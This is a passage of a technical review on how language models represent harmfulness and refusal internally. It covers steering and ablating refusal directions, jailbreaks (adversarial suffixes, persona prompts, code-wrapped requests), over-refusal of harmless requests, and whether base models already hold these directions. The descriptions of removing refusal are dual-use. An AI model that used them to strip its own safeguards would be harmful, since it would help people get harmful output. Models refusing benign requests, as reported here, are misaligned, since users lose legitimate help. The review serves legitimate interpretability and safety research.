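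Researchers could also find either one direction for harmfulness and refusal or two, depending on which layer they examine. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and became less aligned in the late layers.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

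Steering along either direction makes models refuse harmless requests. This result alone can't distinguish the two directions, because a model made to see a harmless request as harmful should also refuse it. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion task, in which refusing a request and judging it harmful call for different words. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

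For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as did steering along the refusal direction.

The bomb case is more informative than the cake case. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but it is also a typical refusal word, so an unchanged "No" could mean either that the refusal direction left the model's judgement alone or that it simply made "No" more likely. With the bomb, adding the refusal direction replaced a correct "Certainly" with a word that, taken literally, denies that a bomb could cause harm. A direction meaning "this is harmful" would have favoured an answer affirming the harm. The refusal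 direction therefore seems to make refusal words more likely regardless of the question, though the test can't establish that the model's underlying judgement stayed the same.

The steering result for harmfulness has held up in one model but not in another. Reblitz-Richardson repeated a version of the task and found that the harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23 percent at first. In a stricter version, which included a random direction of the same length for comparison, the harm direction flipped no Llama replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

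Readings at the end of the instruction may also reflect the final token rather than harm, because harmful and harmless collections may end their prompts differently, as AdvBench and Alpaca do with their full stops. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how far a prompt's score on the harm direction depends on its final token. In 71 of 75 training runs, the final token explained the scores. Among prompts with the same ending, models trained on the same data still largely gave high scores to the same prompts, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.74 in the 21 data recipes examined. The scores therefore contain some signal beyond the final token, but agreement between two models doesn't prove that the signal is harm. Zhao and colleagues' evidence from harmful requests that the model answered is less vulnerable to this objection than a plain probe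 would be, but only if those requests end similarly to the harmless prompts.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes (strings of characters added to a request), persuasion, and ready-made prompt templates. All three lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of the prompts. The model evidently represented those prompts as harmful and answered them anyway. Arditi and colleagues had earlier shown that an adversarial suffix suppressed their refusal direction in a small Qwen model, but because they had only one direction to measure, they could not tell whether the model's recognition of harm had also weakened.

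Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster that its activation at the end of the instruction falls into. Latent Guard correctly classified 75 percent of the persuasion prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically for such classification.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and report that this had minimal impact on the harmfulness signal. Some of that signal may reflect the request's vocabulary, as results from the word-only classifier in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* suggested. Fine-tuning can't change the words of a request, so that part of the signal would remain.

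Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks differ in which signals they disturb. They projected three kinds of successful attack onto the harmfulness and refusal directions in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Only prompts that cast the model as an unrestricted character fit Zhao and colleagues' account, leaving harmfulness high and suppressing refusal. Prompts that hid the request inside code suppressed both signals and landed close to benign prompts. Prompts that an automated attacker had reworded step by step pushed harmfulness below zero, but the model complied even though the refusal direction stayed active.

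The reworded prompts scored high on the refusal direction, but the model did not refuse them, so a high score is not enough to cause a refusal. One possibility is that a late layer's direction, fitted on plain harmful and harmless requests, measures something slightly different on prompts this unusual. Another is that refusing depends on more than this one score. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, since it found no single direction that cleanly separated refusals from compliance when harmfulness was held fixed.

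Chua and colleagues also read activations while the model was writing its answer. On the character and rewording attacks, both signals returned strongly during the response, even where the harmfulness signal had been missing from the prompt. On the code attack, they returned weakly. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. However, the harmfulness signal could reflect subject matter instead, because their response-side harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and benign answers, which also differ in topic. A model that has just written three sentences about explosives will have activations typical of text about explosives, whether or not it recognises the text as harmful.

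Ablating refusal also makes models comply with requests they still recognise as harmful, without any jailbreak. One sign is that Llorente-Saguer's refusal-ablated models still separated harmful from harmless prompts. Reblitz-Richardson also tested moral judgement. In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on the test prompts from 25 percent to zero, while accuracy in judging moral scenarios fell only from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the refusal direction lowered moral accuracy from 75 to 60.4 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 74.7 percent.

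A second experiment suggests why the two models differ. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite judgements and swapped activations between the requests in each pair. Swapping the full activations shifts both the model's moral judgement and its score on the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the directions that carry moral content and measured how much of each shift remained. In OLMo-3, with 42 pairs and 16 such directions, this restricted swap reproduced 66 percent of the shift in judgement but only 24 percent of the shift in refusal score. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced more of the refusal shift, 33 percent. In Llama, at a comparable depth, swapping the moral directions reproduced 79 percent of the judgement shift and 85 percent of the refusal shift, and swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59 percent of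 the refusal shift.

In OLMo-3, refusal appears to depend on a narrow harm signal and little else the model has learned about right and wrong, while in Llama it draws on much more. The evidence for OLMo-3 is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The interval for the refusal figure is 13 to 41 percent, a direct test of the gap between judgement and refusal could not exclude zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of even the most severe requests. Still, the Llama result is a clear exception to any general rule that refusal can be removed without affecting judgement.

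### Refusing a harmless request

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because the wording is alarming. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal states for such requests clustered with those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but with those for refused requests at the end of the prompt. If that is typical, models sometimes refuse a request even though they have correctly represented it as harmless.

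This would explain a familiar trade-off in steering refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe in *LLM-VA* that strengthening refusal reduces jailbreaks but increases over-refusal, while weakening it does the reverse. They attribute this to the direction for deciding to answer being nearly perpendicular to the direction for judging an input benign. Moving every prompt along the first direction therefore does not tend to separate benign prompts from harmful ones. They edit the weights so that the decision to answer depends on whether the model judges the input benign.

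In models that reason before answering, the same error can arise in another way. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B reasoning that made a benign request look incriminating, the model refused all seven times. Reasoning that excused a harmful request turned six of ten refusals into compliance. The samples are tiny, but in this model the decision to refuse could evidently still change after the prompt had ended, so activations read from the prompt could not have determined whether it would refuse.

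### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline harmless questions they can't answer, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, it should play no role in these refusals.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety or privacy grounds, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and phrasing, such as "How can I find the phone number for" somebody. One prompt names a fictional or unsupported target, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another names a real and sensitive target, so the model should decline for safety or privacy reasons. The other two are controls, which make small edits to these prompts so that the request is answerable or benign.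 Subtracting each control's activations from those of its counterpart gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) and a version of each that they had further trained to refuse for both reasons.

At the layer where they agreed most, the two directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type, and found lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific one. This looks like a second finding but follows from the first. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, the lengths along and across the line midway between them are

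$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

With $c = 0.70$ these come to 0.92 and 0.39, and with $c = 0.79$ to 0.95 and 0.32.

In the transfer tests, a probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 82 to 86 percent accurate on new examples of that task and 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, which were not in its training data. A probe that detected harm should have failed on knowledge refusals, so this one must have learned something largely common to both kinds of refusal. That is what one would expect at the last token of the prompt if Zhao and colleagues are right about that position. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was 95 to 96 percent accurate on its own task but only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50. A misplaced threshold could explain part of that failure, since accuracy, unlike AUROC,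 depends on the threshold.

Son and colleagues interpret these findings as a two-step process, in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds in its last layers. The vocabulary associated with the final-layer directions fits this reading. The shared part favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" and disfavours "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two types has "illegal" and "privacy" at its safety end. Adding the directions to answerable prompts generally raised refusal rates, strongly in the retrained Llama and only slightly in the retrained Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that steering along 11 refusal directions produced refusals with different rationales, some citing the model's own limitations.

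The evidence for the order of the two steps is weaker. The two kinds of refusal have near-zero projections on a knowledge-specific direction until the final layers, where they separate sharply, which suggests that the model specifies the type of refusal late. But the projections are not corrected for the size of activations, which often grows with depth, so some of the late separation may come from that growth. The transfer gap between the two probes was also present from the early layers, so information about the type of refusal was too. The order doesn't affect the finding that matters for the hypothesis, which is that a large part of the direction that stops a model from helping with fraud also stops it from inventing a telephone number.

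### Refusal and the model's persona

A model's persona is the character it presents, such as patient, hostile or eager to please. Researchers also use a difference in means to find directions for these traits, with contrasting instructions. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and steered along it while the models answered 313 harmful prompts. They then removed this direction at various later points, with a random direction as a control.

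| Intervention | Llama, refusals | Qwen, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, then a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Persona steering cut Llama's refusals from 97 to 2 percent, but few of the requests the model stopped refusing got useful harmful answers. The researchers classed 56 percent of the steered outputs as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive, and 42 percent as real compliance. A different judge, which scores harmfulness, gave the answers an average of 7 out of 100.

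Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate late in the network, controlling whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. Their strongest result, the recovery to 96.8 percent, is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because removing a direction at the layer where it was just added mostly cancels the addition. They also added the persona late in the network, so it could not have affected earlier layers. The recovery two layers later is better evidence, since the random direction had no effect there. It shows that the persona direction still carries the effect at that depth.

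They also argue that the persona can't be cancelling the refusal direction directly, because the two are almost perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But the effect also depends on the persona vector's length. At a cosine of −0.18, adding a persona vector of length 10 lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 1.8. Whether that is enough to matter depends on how far apart refused and answered prompts normally are along that direction. Adding the refusal direction back in the late layers restored Llama's refusals to between 43 and 66 percent, which is compatible with the persona cancelling the direction directly or suppressing refusal some other way.

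Whichever is right, an intact refusal direction was not enough to produce refusals here. Arditi and colleagues' finding that the direction is sufficient for refusal therefore applies to a model in its usual persona, not to every persona.

### If refusal is what is concentrated

The hypothesis is that safety training concentrates harmfulness, but the best evidence of concentration is about refusal. Refusing a request and recognising that it is harmful are different, and one occurs without the other often enough that evidence about refusal can't be treated as evidence about harmfulness. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness direction varied across risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. This suggests that the model's assessment of harm is less concentrated than its refusal.

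A model without its refusal direction may therefore still recognise harm but have lost the connection between recognising it and acting on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which examines harmful requests in encoded form, points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a lost connection from lost recognition, and that the two call for opposite repairs. A lost connection needs a better link from the harm signal to the response, while lost recognition needs more or better safety data. The paper tried to use a probe to find out which had happened, but the probe failed its quality checks, and the paper reports only behaviour.

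Chua and colleagues tried the first repair. Their training method penalises the model whenever a harmful prompt scores below a margin $m$ on either direction:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

With a margin of 0.5, a jailbreak that scores 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal receives a penalty of 0.4, because only its refusal score is below the margin. Harmless prompts are penalised for scoring above zero on either, and the same rule applies while the model writes its answer. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B, without an increase in over-refusal.

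In the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, the harmfulness and refusal directions also moved closer together. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks, although under the hypothesis, putting both signals on nearly one line should have made it more fragile. The experiment considered only attackers limited to writing prompts, so it leaves open whether the merged direction would be easier to ablate and how ablating it would affect the model's recognition of harm. Still, it shows that concentration can help against one kind of attack even if it hurts against another.

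Reversing the two directions also seems to have different effects. The opposite of refusing is answering, so reversing the refusal direction should only make a model more willing to comply. When Zhao and colleagues pushed against the harmfulness direction, their model denied that a bomb could cause harm, which is a false judgement rather than a malicious aim. The ability to write harmful content may be separate from both refusing and recognising harm, since *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning a model's weights could remove this ability while largely preserving the ability to recognise harm.

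When comparing a model before and after safety training, it is critical which token the activations are read from. Suppose the gap between harmful and harmless prompts doubles at the last token of the full prompt. Training may have improved the model's recognition of harm, or it may only have taught the model to refuse, which would also separate the prompts at that token. A wider gap at the end of the instruction, between prompts with matching endings, would be much better evidence that recognition had improved.

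## Whether the directions exist before safety training

The claim that the refusal direction is "already present" in a base model can mean three things. Let $a$ be the aligned model's refusal direction and $b$ the direction the same method finds in the base model, both of length 1. The weakest claim is expression: the base model's activations have a larger component along $a$ for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Resemblance means that $a$ and $b$ point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine close to 1. Control means that removing $b$ from the aligned model stops refusals and adding it causes them.

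These claims are related. Let $d$ be the base model's difference in means, which points along $b$. If every measurement uses the same prompts, layer and token, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores along $a$ is

$$a\cdot d = \|d\|\,(a\cdot b)$$

Any positive cosine therefore produces some expression. If $d$ has length 10 and the cosine is 0.15, the harmful average is 1.5 higher along $a$. That gap separates the classes almost perfectly if scores within each class have a standard deviation of 0.3.

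Controlling the aligned model with the base model's direction $b$ requires the two directions to be much more similar. If the aligned model's refusal signal has size $s$ along its own direction $a$, ablating $b$ leaves $s\,(1-(a\cdot b)^2)$. That is 19 percent of the signal at a cosine of 0.9, 75 percent at 0.5, and 98 percent at 0.15. A base model can therefore express the aligned model's direction clearly even when its own direction is useless for controlling the aligned model.

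### Expression in base activations

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues used four pairs of base and chat models to test whether base models also express the refusal direction. They took the direction from each chat model, ran harmful and harmless instructions through both models, and measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at the last token. The base models' results were much like the chat models', with high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. They concluded that the direction exists before safety fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

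This is good evidence of expression but little evidence about resemblance or control, because the researchers did not extract a direction from the base models or intervene on them. The base models could be expressing harm, or only the vocabulary of harmful requests, which later training then connected to refusals. The researchers ended every instruction with the same newline character, so a difference in final tokens can't explain the result.

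The appendix also assumes that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which turned out to be wrong.

### Base models that refuse

In a 2024 experiment that Du and colleagues later extended, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is called Vicuna. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. A refusal is a plausible next line when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant.

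The researchers then moved refusal directions between models. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent, but also made it refuse harmless ones. Ablating the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The ablation result is the stronger evidence because it shows that the base model's own refusals depended on the direction. Adding the direction shows only that later layers can turn it into refusal words, which might be true even if the base model never used it.

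The results for LLaMA 1 were different. Steering still induced refusals, but the base model's direction often produced what the researchers called incompetent refusals, in which the model said it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. The researchers concluded that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, and may change it more drastically in LLaMA 1.

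### The base direction in the aligned model

Du and colleagues directly tested whether directions from different training stages resemble each other and control refusal in the Llama-3.1-8B family. They extracted one direction each from the base model, the Instruct model and an SFT-only model. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then ablated the directions and measured the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model still refused.

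| Model tested | No intervention | Own direction ablated | SFT model's direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.17 | – | – |
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.79 | – | 0.99 |
| Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Removing the Instruct model's own direction almost eliminated refusal, while removing the base model's direction had little effect. The Instruct model refused all harmless prompts when its own direction was added, 98 percent with the SFT model's direction, and only 8 percent with the base model's.

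Truthfulness directions, by contrast, transferred almost perfectly. Du and colleagues built probes from the difference between true and false statements and tested them on six datasets. The base model's probes were between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate on the Instruct model's activations than the Instruct model's own probes. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's truthfulness direction also flipped answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as steering with its own. So the refusal direction's failure to transfer doesn't mean that post-training disrupts directions in general.

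The two cases are not fully comparable, however, because the base model could already sort statements into true and false but refused only a fifth of harmful requests. The refusal directions selected for the Llama models also came from three different template tokens, which might partly explain the low cosine similarity.

The choice of token can't explain everything, because in Gemma 2 9B the base and aligned models' directions came from the same layer and token position. Ablating the base model's direction cut the aligned model's refusal rate only from 0.98 to 0.87, while ablating the aligned model's own direction cut it to zero. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's direction cut the rate from 0.85 to 0.13, and the aligned model's own direction cut it to 0.04. Ablation with the base direction therefore mostly worked in Qwen, although Du and colleagues describe the transfer as unsuccessful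 in both model families.

The SFT model has the strangest results in the table. It still refused 79 percent of harmful prompts after its own direction was ablated, yet ablating that same direction in the Instruct model cut refusals to 36 percent. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 59 percent for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. Adding a random direction of the same length would have been a useful control for the first suggestion. The second is hard to assess because the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. It is Tülu 3 SFT, which a different organisation trained from the same base model on different data.

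### Why transfer runs mostly one way

The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict, even though both include Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The 2024 researchers mainly moved directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues moved them from base models to aligned ones. For LLaMA 1, the 2024 researchers report one test of a base direction in a chat model, and it also failed.

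One-way transfer can happen even if the two models refuse in the same way. Suppose that in both models, the first coordinate reflects the subject of the request and the second controls refusal. Harmless prompts lie at (0, 0), harmful prompts that the model refuses at (2, 4), and harmful prompts that it answers at (2, 0). The aligned model refuses every harmful prompt, so its difference in means is (2, 4). The base model refuses one in five, so its difference in means is (2, 0.8).

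Ablating the aligned model's direction moves a refused prompt to (0, 0) in either model. Ablating the base model's direction moves it to about (−1.1, 2.8), which leaves 69 percent of the refusal signal. The base model refuses so few harmful prompts that its direction mostly reflects their subject matter. If the base direction fails to transfer to the aligned model, that doesn't prove safety training built a new mechanism, because the mechanism may already exist in the base model but be hard to measure there.

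This explanation only goes so far. If the base model refuses a share $p$ of harmful prompts and the aligned model refuses all of them, then however far subject matter separates the classes in this example, the cosine between the two directions is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{p}}{1+p}$$

For the Llama-3.1 base model, which refused 21 percent, the minimum cosine is 0.76. A very low cosine means something else also differs, either the token position or how the model represents refusal.

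### Refusal directions across training stages

The most precise measurement of resemblance comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Reblitz-Richardson extracted refusal directions from the base and Instruct models with 7 billion weights and found a cosine of 0.155 between them, with an interval of 0.147 to 0.162. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and 95 percent of random directions matched to the spread of the activations fell below 0.070. Directions from separate halves of the prompts agreed closely, so noise does not explain the low cosine. In the example with identical mechanisms, a cosine this low would require the base model to refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful prompts.

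Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining leaves only a weak precursor of the refusal direction and that post-training builds most of it. The paper contrasts this with the three directions that carry moral content, which reached a cosine of 0.999 with their final form by the end of pretraining. But this figure compares pretraining checkpoints with one another. The cosine between the base and aligned versions of the moral directions, which is the figure comparable to refusal's 0.155, fell to 0.757 at SFT and stayed there through DPO and reinforcement learning. The gap between the moral directions and refusal is still large, but smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests.

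The base model's refusal direction didn't move closer to the aligned model's late in pretraining, either. Across 13 checkpoints from the last pretraining stage, it converged towards its final direction in the base model, but its cosine with the aligned direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. These checkpoints all came after the midtraining stage that introduced instruction data, so we can't tell from them whether that data created the weak precursor.

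A low cosine is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that the direction is clearly expressed. Reblitz-Richardson found that the aligned refusal direction lies in the tenth of the space where activations vary least. If activations in the base model vary as little along this direction, even a small gap between the harmful and harmless averages could separate the two classes well.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, used 60 AdvBench prompts to estimate refusal directions at five released checkpoints from a single training pipeline, that of the smaller and older OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. The base model refused little, and ablating the estimated direction barely changed its behaviour. Every later checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts before ablation. A direction that controlled refusal was present by the end of SFT. The directions from SFT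 onwards were closely aligned with the final one, but ablation had much more effect after DPO.

This resembles the odd result for the SFT model in the Llama family, but here the SFT model is an ancestor of the final model. So the mismatch between pipelines is probably not the only reason ablation failed in Du and colleagues' SFT model. It is unclear whether DPO itself is responsible, since the stages also differ in their data and length of training. The finding shows that a model can have a refusal direction close to its final one before its refusals depend on that direction alone.

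Labunets also looked at how training might produce the direction. A small training step towards a refusal moved the model's activations along the refusal direction, while a step towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the other way. This is consistent with refusal training building the direction but does not establish it, because Labunets took these steps from the finished Instruct model, in which the direction already controlled refusals. Any step that makes refusal more likely in that model would tend to move activations along the direction, however the direction first arose.

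A stronger test is to train the same base model in several ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a method that learns from preference pairs. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning.

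The three methods produced different directions, which suggests that safety training does more than attach refusals to one inherited direction. However, in Gemma the directions partly converged again in the middle layers, and the cosine between SFT and ORPO was still 0.72 to 0.8 in later layers. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a somewhat different dataset, and not all of its difference from SFT comes from the method.

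The probes in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* detected harmfulness in base models, which is evidence that concepts of harm come from pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from weaker evidence. They swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and found that a swap at the first layer usually already affected refusal. But activations at the first layer represent little more than the words themselves, so the swap could affect refusal simply by changing the words.

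### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Base models may not show what models are like before safety training, because many recent ones were pretrained on text from safety-trained models. ChatGPT's refusals have spread across the web since its release in November 2022 and ended up in later models' pretraining data. Qwen2's pretraining data also include both text that earlier Qwen models generated and a large set of instructions. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, which could also make refusals more likely by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests. The data for Qwen 1.5 are less well documented.

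The main reply is that LLaMA 1, whose web data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. The base version of Pythia 12B, trained on an older public text collection called the Pile, refused 13 percent of them under plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them when its prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. No matching figure is available for harmless requests, so Pythia may have refused those too, and its answers were often nonsense. Still, these models show that a base model can refuse without having learned from chatbot text. One suggested explanation for the refusals that claimed incompetence is that people often write online that they are sorry but can't help because they don't know how.

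The reply is weaker than it seems because it concerns behaviour rather than directions. Of the three models in the transfer experiment, LLaMA 1 has the least contaminated pretraining data, but ablation failed on its base model. The best evidence that safety training inherits a working refusal direction comes from Qwen and Gemma, where the chat model's direction did control the base model's refusals, but both may have had some of that training early, through contaminated pretraining data. Because LLaMA 1 is the only clean model and was also less capable than Gemma, we can't tell whether contamination or capability explains the difference.

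Contamination doesn't guarantee a shared direction, either. Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and answers during midtraining, yet its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the aligned model's. Base models also vary in how often they refuse. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are benign. The base version of Qwen3-8B refused 17.2 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

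If refusals in the pretraining data create the direction, the hypothesis would mainly need rewording. Examples of refusal would still be the cause, but they would have acted before safety training. Comparing a base model trained on such data with its aligned version would then understate the examples' effect.

### What preference training leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied whether the harmful tendencies a model learns in pretraining survive safety training. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from before the chatbot era. They trained a probe for toxic language and used it to find neurons in the MLP layers that push the model towards insults and obscenities. They then applied DPO using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They had 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000.

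DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. The model's weights hardly changed, and each set, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons could still promote toxic words, but they fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. When the researchers made a few of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, which shows that DPO had bypassed the tendency without erasing it.

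Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, about 3 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma. The lower activation of toxic neurons is therefore a minor part of the explanation, particularly in the newer models.

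Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved it towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activations of only the neurons that reduced toxicity, the effect exceeded DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral, and reached roughly 85 percent of it in Llama and 94 percent in Gemma. Leaving out the neurons that worked in the opposite direction made this test easier to pass, but the result still supports the view that DPO makes a widely distributed adjustment. Yang and colleagues do not dispute the finding that the weights barely change.

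The toxicity experiments did not test refusal. GPT-2 medium was continuing sentences, with no request to judge or decline, so the results don't show whether it recognised harm. They do show that a single direction can summarise a change that training has spread over an entire network, because DPO moved the residual stream by a fairly consistent offset from prompt to prompt. But Lee and colleagues measured that offset on prompts that provoke toxic language. If ordinary prompts shifted equally, the distance between the two kinds would not have changed.

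## Whether safety training widens the separation

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training on safety data pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart inside the model, and that this follows from what the loss function estimates. Their plots of Qwen2.5 show the two kinds of prompt overlapping in the base model and forming separate clusters in the instruction-tuned one. They set out to explain why such clusters, which other researchers had already noticed, appear.

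### From preference losses to a classifier

Let $D^+$ be the distribution of prompts together with their preferred answers, and $D^-$ the distribution of prompts together with their dispreferred ones. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the ratio $R(x,y) = p^+(y\mid x)/p^-(y\mid x)$ is how many times likelier the answer is among the preferred answers than among the dispreferred ones. A divergence condenses all these ratios into one number, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

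$$D_f(D^+\,\|\,D^-) = \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[f(R)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, and each choice of $f$ gives a different divergence. Nobody can compute $R$ for every possible text, but there is an indirect route. Take any function $T$ that assigns a score to a prompt and its answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[f^*(T)] \;\le\; D_f(D^+\,\|\,D^-)$$

where $f^*$ is a second function derived from $f$, and the best possible $T$ makes the two sides equal. Searching for the score that makes the left side as large as possible therefore gives an estimate of the divergence.

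A language model in preference training supplies such a score. DPO and its relatives rate an answer by $r = \beta \log (p/p_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the answer becomes likelier than it was in the frozen copy. If $T$ is an increasing function of $r$, then minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[T(r)] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[f^*(T(r))]$$

is the same search with the sign reversed, and the lowest possible loss is $-D_f$.

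Haldar and colleagues match the existing losses to divergences in this way. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which uses $r$ to classify answers as preferred or dispreferred, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its lowest loss is $\ln 4$ minus twice the divergence, which is 1.39 when the distributions of preferred and dispreferred answers are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. KTO, which also learns from single answers marked good or bad, corresponds to total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of answers. DPO has its own divergence. According to an online summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, that divergence levels off when preferred and dispreferred answers are very different, which would make DPO a poor fit for safety data.

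Suppose that for requests about bombs, refusals make up 90 percent of the preferred answers and 10 percent of the dispreferred ones. The ratio $R$ is then 9 for refusing and 1/9 for complying, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37, and BCO's loss can't go below 0.65. The score that minimizes the loss is $\ln R$, which is 2.2 for a refusal and −2.2 for compliance. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the old ones times $R$. A model that refused 20 percent of these requests before training would refuse 95 percent afterward ($1.8/(1.8 + 0.09)$).

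The theory has a small gap at the division in that last step. The estimate is exact only if the score can take any value, but $r$ comes from probabilities that must add up to 1. A score of $\ln 9$ would require a refusal probability of 9 times 20 percent, or 180 percent. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 and keeps the answers in the right order, but it lowers every score for that prompt, so the loss no longer exactly equals the divergence.

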